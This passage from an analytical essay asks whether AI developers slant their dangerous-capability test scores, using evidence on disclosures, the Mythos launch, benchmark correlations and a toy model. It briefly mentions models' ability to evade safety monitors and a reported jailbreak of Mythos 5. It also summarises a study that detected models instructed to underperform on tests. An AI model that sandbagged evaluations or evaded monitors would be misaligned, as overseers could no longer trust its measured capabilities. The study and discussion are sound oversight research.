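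Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, supports sharing loss figures but doesn't think a limit should be based on loss alone. One of his objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could easily game the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. This would cost almost nothing, and customers wouldn't notice because nobody chooses a model by its pretraining loss.

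A developer could also keep within the limit honestly and still build a much stronger model, because the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining rewards a model for good answers and barely affects its loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

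| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

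Outsiders would also have trouble checking the numbers. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures can't be compared across companies. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. Kaplan wants independent auditors inside the companies. He also wants to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

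According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, and Anthropic had already said it preferred capability tests. But Mowshowitz, who welcomed OpenAI's proposal, raised two of the same problems: perplexity does not reflect anything done after pretraining, and differences in data and training make it hard to compare companies.

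Kaplan's alternatives wouldn't remove the incentive either. If an index of coding and science benchmarks decided whether a company could keep training, the company would have a reason to want low scores on tests it also uses in its advertising. Faking a low score would at least cost the company money by putting off customers. This is all still hypothetical, since the limits are only proposals.

### Why developers still report high scores

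One objection to this view is that developers often report high danger findings, even though these cost them money in the short term.

| When | Developer | Threshold | What the developer declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and released it with ASL-3 protections |
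| July 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | It treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Helping to make weapons of mass destruction | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, set below the threshold itself |
| August to September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | It could not rule out the threshold, delayed the model, then confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had met it |
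| November 2026 | Anthropic | AI speeding up AI research | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models |

In the first two cases the developer didn't have firm evidence of a crossing, so if it simply wanted low findings, it could have waited for proof. The latest case also came at an awkward time for Anthropic, just before its stock market listing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

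Developers that expect to exist in ten years also have a good selfish reason to learn what their models can do and to report danger honestly. If someone used a model to attack a hospital after its developer had reported that the model was weak at hacking, the developer could face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. SB 53 makes such failures harder to hide. Delaney and colleagues note that it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if people could soon be killed or badly hurt.

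This objection is strong against the idea that developers hide every high score, but weaker against the idea that they lean towards low ones. Drug makers also face lawsuits and lost trust when they miss a side effect, yet manufacturer-funded studies of inhaled corticosteroids found significant side effects about half as often as other studies did.

Developers may want low danger scores partly because the losses from a delayed release are immediate and nearly certain, while the harm from a missed danger may come years later, or never, and may be hard to trace to one model. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that, so even a selfish, far-sighted developer would take less care than the rest of us would like.

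Some of the declarations were also less of a burden on the developers than they appear. Anthropic made its November declaration in a filing to investors, where leaving out a serious risk can lead to lawsuits, so it had a legal reason to disclose. The declaration was based on future models, so it didn't reclassify any model then on sale. And a company whose safeguards are ready, as Anthropic's were when it released Opus 4, has already done much of what a finding of high danger would require.

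Even declarations that go against a developer's interests, such as the one about Astra, are compatible with a moderate bias. In the drug research, favourable results were 27% more common in industry studies, but many of those studies still had unfavourable results. A developer with a similar bias would declare that a model had crossed a threshold when the result was clear, but would miss some of the close cases. The declarations show that a preference for low scores doesn't decide every case, but they don't rule out such a preference, because a developer that wrongly judges a model to be just under a threshold has nothing to declare.

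## The view that a high danger score helps the developer

A developer that announces its model may have crossed a danger threshold also tells everyone that the model is unusually powerful. On this view, that publicity is worth more to the company than the safeguards and delays cost it, so published danger scores would be too high.

A customer who reads that a model broke into a well-protected computer system can reasonably infer that it would also be good at finding bugs in an accounting program. Drug research has no close parallel, because strong side effects don't make an antidepressant more appealing to buyers.

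### Leicht's argument

Leicht gives the fullest statement of this view in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay on the politics of AI testing written when OpenAI's o1 model was new. He argues that "capability findings play well for developers". OpenAI says it is approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and tests that find its models able to plan and scheme make that claim easier to believe. A warning about hacking or biological weapons likewise suggests that the model has skills in those areas.

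Leicht thinks developers promote striking results, for example through the access they give outside testers and through what they feature in system cards, neither of which requires changing a score. He doesn't accuse them of inventing results.

Outside testers have their own reasons to prefer dramatic findings. According to Leicht, news of a frightening new skill is popular with journalists, company founders and social media users, which puts pressure on testing organisations to run the tests most likely to produce such news. Many of these organisations also share funders with policy groups that campaign for more testing. If he is right, an outside tester's score may not be a neutral baseline either. The university scientists who studied statins in animals probably had a similar preference for striking results.

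The pressure affects some tests more than others. Leicht separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it is likely to do), and he thinks a model that could deceive its users makes almost as good a headline if it did so in 1% of trials as in 50%. Few readers reward the tester who works out the true rate. A developer may also want different results from the two kinds of test. Customers will pay for a model that can break into computers, but few of them want one that tends to do so unprompted.

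Part of Leicht's argument is now out of date. When he wrote, no government required a model to achieve particular test results before release, and companies' own commitments were vague, so a frightening result brought publicity with almost no drawbacks. He expected tests to remain somewhere between a burden and a boost for developers until governments attached firmer consequences to them. High scores have since come to carry more serious drawbacks, which should make developers want them less.

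### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

Critics most often have in mind the launch of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic announced the new model in *Project Glasswing* (2026) but declined to put it on general sale. The company wrote that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

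Anthropic backed this up with examples. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

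Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June 2, when the company published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it was adding about 150 organisations.

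In Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (April 21, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" while discussing Mythos. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had already told her staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was built on fear, restriction and control by a small elite, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Altman and Dresser were competing with Anthropic for the same business customers, so their opinion of its motives is weak evidence by itself. Four months later, OpenAI itself delayed a model because it might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

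Still, some details of the launch look like good salesmanship. The credits worked as a free trial for some of the largest technology buyers in the world. Once they ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, five times what Anthropic charged that June for Opus 4.8, its strongest model without such restrictions. Participants could reach Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are launch partners and take a cut when their customers use Anthropic's models. Right after describing the danger, Anthropic's announcement also explained that the hacking skill came from strong coding and reasoning, and then showed that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tests.

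In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Mythos may have helped, but Anthropic's sales were already growing very fast, and nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of having a better model.

Critics can also point to how quickly the restrictions loosened. On June 9, nine weeks after saying it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5.2 later did. The release looks less like a retreat because Anthropic had said in its April announcement that it wanted to sell models of this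 class widely once it had safeguards that could block the worst outputs. Still, nine weeks is quick for a danger the company had described in such grave terms.

### The case that the warnings were sincere

A Platformer columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, defends the AI companies' chief executives on this point. He notes that they were issuing such warnings long before they had much to sell. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The columnist treats Mythos as confirmation that they meant their warnings.

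The 2015 warning is good evidence of sincerity because it can't have been written to sell a model that didn't exist. It is less relevant to a test score in 2026, because a person can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still enjoy the publicity when a test supports that belief. Someone who expects to find danger may also be quicker to accept a high score without checking it. Similarly, drug researchers who sincerely believe in a drug can design trials that favour it.

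Employees who were not promoting a product provide better evidence. *模型太强而不敢发布* ("Models too powerful to release"; 刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a press report based on more than 20 insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic. In that report, many staff were no longer sure that the companies' unreleased models were safe to sell, and some worried that executives would put profit first. People who only wanted to promote their employer would be unlikely to voice that worry. The article also notes that some members of the public suspect all of this is the industry's usual bragging.

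Anthropic has also asked for rules that a company using danger as marketing should not want. Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework in June that would require the largest developers to test for biological, cyber and other catastrophic risks, publish what they find, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. The rules would apply above a threshold of revenue and spending, so they would mostly cover Anthropic and its biggest rivals, not the smaller competitors that companies sometimes hope to burden by supporting regulation.

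Restricting Mythos Preview presumably cost Anthropic some sales as well, although perhaps fewer than it seems. Dresser claimed in her memo that Anthropic had failed to buy enough computing power. If so, the company would have had trouble serving a large, expensive model to everyone anyway.

A company can sincerely warn about its model's dangers and also use the warning as marketing, so resolving the dispute over its motives wouldn't show whether its results are slanted. It matters more whether a higher score would have helped the company, which depends on the skill being tested.

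### Which dangerous skills are for sale

Leicht's argument is strongest where the dangerous skill is itself the product. How far that is true varies a lot between the three areas that developers' safety frameworks mainly cover.

| Skill | Who would pay for it | Does a high danger score help the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Security teams, software makers, banks | Yes, directly |
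| Speeding up AI research | The developer itself, and investors who bet on it | Yes, mostly with investors |
| Designing proteins and planning laboratory work | Drug companies, university laboratories | Somewhat, but harmless tests can show the same skill |
| Making a pathogen more deadly | Almost nobody a company would accept as a customer | Hardly at all |

In cybersecurity, customers want models with offensive as well as defensive skills. Anthropic expected its Glasswing partners to use Mythos Preview for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. A model needs offensive skill to do this well.

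Anthropic sells the same model as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so it doesn't charge extra for Mythos's looser safeguards. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos as the company's most capable class of model for cybersecurity and biology research, and says that Claude Security, a separate product, now runs on it. Since October 6, vetted security teams have also been able to apply for versions of Anthropic's cheaper models that refuse fewer requests.

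In the benchmark table on that page, most scores come from models with their safeguards on, but the cybersecurity scores are those of Mythos 5.2 and of Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". Anthropic chose these over the lower scores that ordinary customers would get, which would also have been accurate. The choice is sensible on a page aimed at security teams, who can apply for the looser version, but a company that only wanted low danger scores wouldn't make it.

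AI research is different because the developer is the main user of that ability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced as an achievement that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, an AI system that can carry out research tasks on its own. Yet the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists AI self-improvement among the risks the company tracks, and Anthropic tracks it too, because AI could improve AI faster than people can check what it is doing. Reaching such a goal before a rival attracts investors and good researchers, so both companies have reason to want a high score, even though it brings them closer to a risk threshold.

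An outside finding can help in the same way. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first release since METR assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Some readers would have taken that as a warning about the new model and others as a recommendation.

Within biology, protein design and weapons development have very different markets. Drug companies and university laboratories want help designing proteins, and Anthropic's own scientists used Mythos 5 to speed up that work roughly tenfold, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The company now runs a verification programme for life scientists like the one for security teams. But it tries to keep out people who want help with a biological weapon. WDBO's *Anthropic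 says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that the company stopped bad actors from using its models for research that could have led to such weapons.

A high score on a weapons test might still impress a drug company by suggesting that the model knows a lot of biology, but the developer can make that point much more safely by publishing a high score on protein design. It has no comparable substitute in cybersecurity, because the same test of finding security flaws can often look either harmless or frightening.

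Researchers could check the second view. If developers inflate the scores that help sell their models, they should inflate hacking scores more than weapons scores. The weapons scores might even be too low, as the first view holds.

### Customers and regulators

A score that pleases one reader can lead another to do the developer serious harm. Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

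The order reportedly came after Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, wrote that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China obtaining the model. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert.

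A jailbreak of a weak model would be very unlikely to have reached the White House. Officials reacted strongly because they believed that Mythos 5 was dangerous, and Anthropic's launch post had called the model's cybersecurity skills the strongest of any model in the world. That claim was meant to attract security teams, but it was probably also of some use to people arguing for the ban. This doesn't show that the claim caused the ban, since the government had been discussing these skills with Anthropic for months and could run its own tests.

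Officials don't always restrict a model that worries them. In the days around the Mythos Preview launch, according to Platformer, the vice president and the treasury secretary reportedly questioned technology executives about the security of AI models. Trump administration officials also urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos on their own systems, while British financial regulators hurried to assess the risks. Fear of the model thus brought Anthropic potential customers as well as scrutiny.

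A high danger score brings in customers one at a time, but it can also lead to a government order that stops sales to all of them overnight. A developer that thinks such an order is unlikely will prefer a high score, while one that has just been through an order may reconsider. Anthropic's experience in June should have moved it somewhat towards preferring a low score, but it advertised its hacking scores in November, so that experience evidently didn't deter it.

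### What Anthropic told investors

Launch posts are a poor guide to what a company believes, because companies risk little by exaggerating in them. Documents for investors are somewhat better, because misleading investors carries penalties. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must give US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Its risk factors section describes what could go wrong.

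The warnings are extreme for such documents. Anthropic told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) in Fortune. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared the length of technology companies' risk sections. Anthropic's was the longest at 69,800 words. The quantum computing company Quantinuum was second with 50,400, and Meta had 15,600.

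Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had nearly the opposite impression. He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats problems with the models' own behaviour mostly as ordinary business matters, and downplays the danger "quite a lot". He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. He and Mills may both be right, because a very long list of risks can still cover the worst one in a few sentences.

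Mowshowitz's reading counts against a simple version of the second view, because Anthropic would have little reason to soften its language in the document that matters most to investors if frightening them were good for the share price. But he also found that the filing presents automated AI research to investors as central to the business, although safety staff read about it as a threat. According to him, the core plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

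The risk section is weak evidence about slant because shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, but have little to complain about if it listed a disaster that never came. Lawyers therefore tend to include everything. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a newsletter, pointed out that Anthropic had a further reason to do so. If the company had played the danger down, one of its own heads of safety research would have been on record contradicting it. The newsletter also observed that risk factors exist to warn people that they could lose money, so securities law has no settled way to describe a danger to everyone.

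The penalties ought to do more to deter false claims about what the models can already do, because such claims could mislead people into paying too much for the shares. They do much less to deter exaggeration in system cards and launch posts, where most of the scores appear.

### Publicity and inflation

The evidence so far shows that developers eagerly publicise some danger findings, particularly in cybersecurity, but not that those findings were wrong. A company can publicise an accurate score heavily without biasing it.

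The Mythos Preview launch shows that a developer can get a lot of publicity without exaggeration. Some of the flaws Anthropic described were real enough that the software's maintainers fixed them. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the description by April. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD would be hard to fake under these conditions. But a list of the best finds doesn't show how often the model raised false alarms, or how it would do against a network whose owners were actively defending it. Someone other than Anthropic would need to test both to check for exaggeration.

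A developer has many ways to push a danger score too high, such as testing hacking on a practice network with no defenders, reporting the best of many attempts, or training the model on tasks very similar to the test.

Much of what a developer would do to raise a danger score is what a careful tester should do anyway. A company that wants a high score has a reason to work hard at drawing out what its model can do, which makes the score more accurate, up to a point. If developers do prefer high scores on hacking tests, their published results may be closer to the truth than those of a company that hoped to find nothing.

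Exaggeration would do harm too. Leicht worries that people will learn to ignore alarming results if they keep appearing and each is followed by a normal release and no disaster. Opponents of regulation could then point to the earlier alarms when a serious one arrives.

To show that a developer inflated its score, a researcher would need an impartial tester to get a lower one with the same model version, tools and number of attempts. Neither Leicht's essay nor the quarrel over Mythos includes such a comparison.

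## The view that overlapping tests limit the bias

The first two views disagree about whether a developer prefers low or high danger scores, but both assume it can influence them. The third view is that it mostly can't, because the same underlying ability produces both the danger scores and the scores on ordinary capability tests.

### Why one score gives the other away

Finding a security flaw is a lot like fixing an ordinary bug. Both require the model to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles strange input, and run tests until it has an answer. Anthropic made the same connection when it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

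An official who has seen a model's coding scores can therefore roughly predict its hacking scores. If the system card reports much lower hacking scores, the official has reason to ask whether the testers tried hard enough. Customers and rivals can also run their own tests once the model is on sale. The developer knows this, so it can understate a danger score only by as much as readers will attribute to ordinary variation between tests. Exaggeration has the same limit, since readers would doubt a very high hacking score for a model with mediocre coding scores.

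A developer also cannot easily build a model that is good at one and bad at the other. The maker of an anticoagulant has a similar problem, because a dose that prevents more clots also causes more bleeding.

The argument works only if scores on overlapping tests normally move together and readers notice when they don't. Even then, the overlap limits bias only in the scores, and the developer can still word its conclusions as it likes.

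### How far benchmark scores move together

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting for how long it reasons) that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. The scores came from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. Zhu used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that captures the most variance, the usual measure of how much the models differ. That sum captured 79.4% of the variance. In random data of the same size, the best sum would capture more than 15% only about one time in twenty.

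Zhu also tried predicting scores on the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank customer's request. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores.

Even an overlap this strong leaves a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If a developer reported one score a third of a standard deviation too low, that score would be well within the ordinary scatter, and a reader comparing it with the other scores would see nothing odd. The overlap should therefore expose large distortions but not modest ones, and the drug research mostly found modest ones.

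Some of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from release dates. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will rank a 2023 model below a 2026 one. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's dominant factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The confidence interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true change could be zero or large.

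The same caveat applies to Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*. It reports rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But benchmark scores will correlate more strongly across models from many years than across only recent ones. Most readers of system cards compare models released a few months apart, so for them one score is a weaker guide to another than these figures suggest.

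Another Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a less dominant first component, which captured about half the variance in a wider collection of tests. The collection included tests of vision and computer use, with estimates filling in the missing scores. A second component was on the edge of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness".

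Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to do without a second component. They gave each model *m* one capability number *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores about 73%. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, this simple formula predicted scores well. It accounted for 81% of the variance, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its misses followed a pattern, though. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

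*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of weaker models, more than 4,000 of them, all openly available. A structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the models' answers well, including answers held back to test it. The paper also found that post-training, the stage after pretraining, can push results on some benchmarks in opposite directions.

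These results don't show why the scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have a single ability, and developers can only raise that one ability, which improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores look about the same in both. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at mathematics.

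The third view depends on something close to the deep world. In the contingent world, a developer could leave out a skill that hardly any customer pays for, such as making a pathogen more deadly, and its model's low score on that skill could then be accurate. Hacking is different even in the contingent world, because security teams want it and developers invest in it.

### Do these samples include dangerous capabilities?

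Most of the overlapping tests don't measure dangerous capabilities. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks does. They cover professional work, command-line tasks, banking, tool use, science questions, physics problems, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Only one of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, Cybench, tests hacking. The 79.4% figure therefore shows that marketable capabilities rise together, but only suggests that dangerous ones rise with them.

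The most direct evidence is an older paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It computed a general capability score for 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks and compared it with their scores on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The paper counted wrong answers on WMDP as good, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to answer more of the questions correctly. The correlations were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, although a single test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test.

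Those were models like Llama 2 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than anything a developer would now test against a threshold. A more recent analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), sorted benchmarks into four groups by the skill they draw on. The WMDP chemistry and biology questions fell in the same group as the science questions of GPQA and the hard mathematics of FrontierMath. Long agentic tasks, including the software test SWE-Bench Pro, formed a different group. The data covered only about 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and the researchers arrived at these four groups only after adding assumptions, for example that a new release usually improves on the one before it.

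If the grouping is right, a company can't plausibly claim that its model excels at science but is ignorant of dangerous chemistry, though it could more plausibly claim to have a model that is excellent at software engineering and mediocre at biology. How well one score predicts another depends on which two we compare.

### Biology tests that measure different things

WMDP is also one of the easier danger tests, and the same may not hold for harder ones. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) compared the three public benchmarks that developers used most often for biological risk.

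| Benchmark | What the questions ask | How close to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | Research tasks, such as finding an error that the test's makers put into a published protocol | General biology |
| WMDP | Textbook-style facts about hazardous biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, but like a science quiz |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems with complex virus experiments, often with images | Know-how relevant to making animal pathogens |

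Ho and Berg point out that an attacker gains little from a model that finds errors in a protocol, because the correct protocol is public. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are meant to have no answers online, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg therefore consider this test far more informative about real risk than the other two.

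By June 2025 the other two tests were largely saturated, with models scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could barely tell them apart. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer give any information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

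A reader can use a general biology score to check a danger score only while the general score still distinguishes between models, which is a problem for the third view. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks on LAB-Bench, a developer can report excellent general biology and weak virology troubleshooting without the two looking inconsistent. Some models may really have such gaps. SecureBio, an outside tester that specialises in biological risk, tested models before their release and found strong high-level reasoning alongside blind spots on dual-use topics (those with both medical and harmful uses).

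### A small model of the two slants

Suppose the scores overlap and readers compare them. In a simple model, both slants then shrink to zero only in a special case. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A developer chooses *x*, the slant in its marketable scores, and *y*, the slant in its danger scores. It picks the values that maximise

*a*·*x* − *b*·*y* − (*k*/2)(*x*² + *y*²) − (*g*/2)(*x* − *y*)².

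Here *a* is what the company gains for each unit by which it overstates its marketable scores, and *b* is what it gains for each unit by which it understates its danger scores. The third term is what the company loses by distorting any score, for example through objections from honest staff or the risk of exposure, and *k* sets its size. The last term is the penalty when readers notice that the two scores disagree. A large *g* means that the tests overlap a lot and readers are paying attention.

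At the maximum, a small change in either slant gains nothing, so both derivatives are zero:

- for *x*: *a* − *kx* − *g*(*x* − *y*) = 0
- for *y*: −*b* − *ky* + *g*(*x* − *y*) = 0

Adding the two equations cancels the terms in *g* and gives *x* + *y* = (*a* − *b*)/*k*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *x* − *y* = (*a* + *b*)/(*k* + 2*g*). The table gives both values for three developers, all with *k* = 1.

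| Developer's motives | *g* | Marketable slant *x* | Danger slant *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wants sales (*a* = 4, *b* = 2) | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Mostly fears thresholds (*a* = 2, *b* = 4) | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| | 4 | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| Wants both scores high (*a* = 4, *b* = −2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| | 4 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

With no penalty, the first developer behaves as the first view predicts, overstating its marketable scores and understating its danger scores. As the penalty grows, the danger slant rises to zero and then becomes positive. The developer still prefers low danger scores, but it cares more about looking good at programming, and a high programming score needs a matching hacking score to be believable. The danger slant changes sign when *g* = *bk*/(*a* − *b*), which is 1 for this developer. The closer *b* is to *a*,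 the more overlap this takes, and if *b* is at least as large as *a*, the sign never changes.

The second developer ends up understating its model's danger and also plays down its programming ability a little, so that the low danger score looks credible. The shared limits on general ability that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would push a developer this way, even though the company makes its money by selling the model.

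The sum *x* + *y* doesn't depend on *g*, so overlap spreads the bias over both scores without reducing the net bias. With a strong overlap, both slants take the sign of the stronger motive. They shrink towards zero together only when the two motives are equally strong and opposed. If *a* and *b* are both 3, for example, the slants are 3 and −3 with no penalty, but 0.33 and −0.33 when *g* is 4.

If the second view is correct and a high danger score helps the company, overlap offers almost no protection. The third developer's two scores are both too high, so they agree and raise no suspicion. Overlap even increases the danger slant from 2 to 2.89.

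### Thresholds and inattentive readers

Safety frameworks attach consequences to thresholds, whereas the model treats each extra unit on a danger test as equally bad for the developer. A slightly higher score matters almost nothing to the developer well below a threshold, but at the threshold it can mean new safeguards or a delayed release. So *b* is near zero most of the time and jumps at the threshold.

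For the developer with *a* = 4 and *g* = 4, the danger slant is 1.78 when *b* is 0 and −2.67 when *b* jumps to 8 as the model nears a threshold. A researcher who averaged this company's danger scores over several models might find almost no bias, even though the scores were too low when a decision depended on them.

In the model, the developer also cuts its marketable scores at that moment, to −1.33. A real company is unlikely to rewrite its whole launch post because of one awkward biology test. It would probably accept a visible mismatch and offer an explanation, such as that its AI model specialises in coding. Readers might believe this, given how much AI models do specialise.

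The penalty *g* also depends on somebody comparing the two scores. Customers mostly read launch posts, and regulators mostly read system cards. Even a diligent reader may lack the information to make the comparison. Ho and Berg found that developers described most of their non-public biology tests so briefly that outsiders couldn't tell what the tests measured. People also rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's tests, except on the public benchmarks that had saturated.

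Testers may also run the two kinds of test under different conditions. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives an example from Google DeepMind. The company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

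Outsiders could do better if they had the answers to individual questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a method from school examinations that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. A test-taker who gets hard questions right but fails easy ones stands out. They instructed models to underperform on certain categories of question and caught 90% of these runs, while wrongly flagging 10% of honest ones. A model that underperformed evenly on everything looked like a weaker model, so they had to compare it with its own earlier results to detect the underperformance.

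This suggests that an evenly spread slant is safer for a developer than a selective one, as in the model when *g* is large. But the experiment used models instructed to do badly on public safety questions, not developers who had tested half-heartedly. Developers also rarely publish question-by-question answers for their danger tests.

### Refusals and test scores

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the easiest way to separate the two kinds of score. It lowers the hacking score without anyone falsifying results, and it needn't change the score for fixing ordinary bugs.

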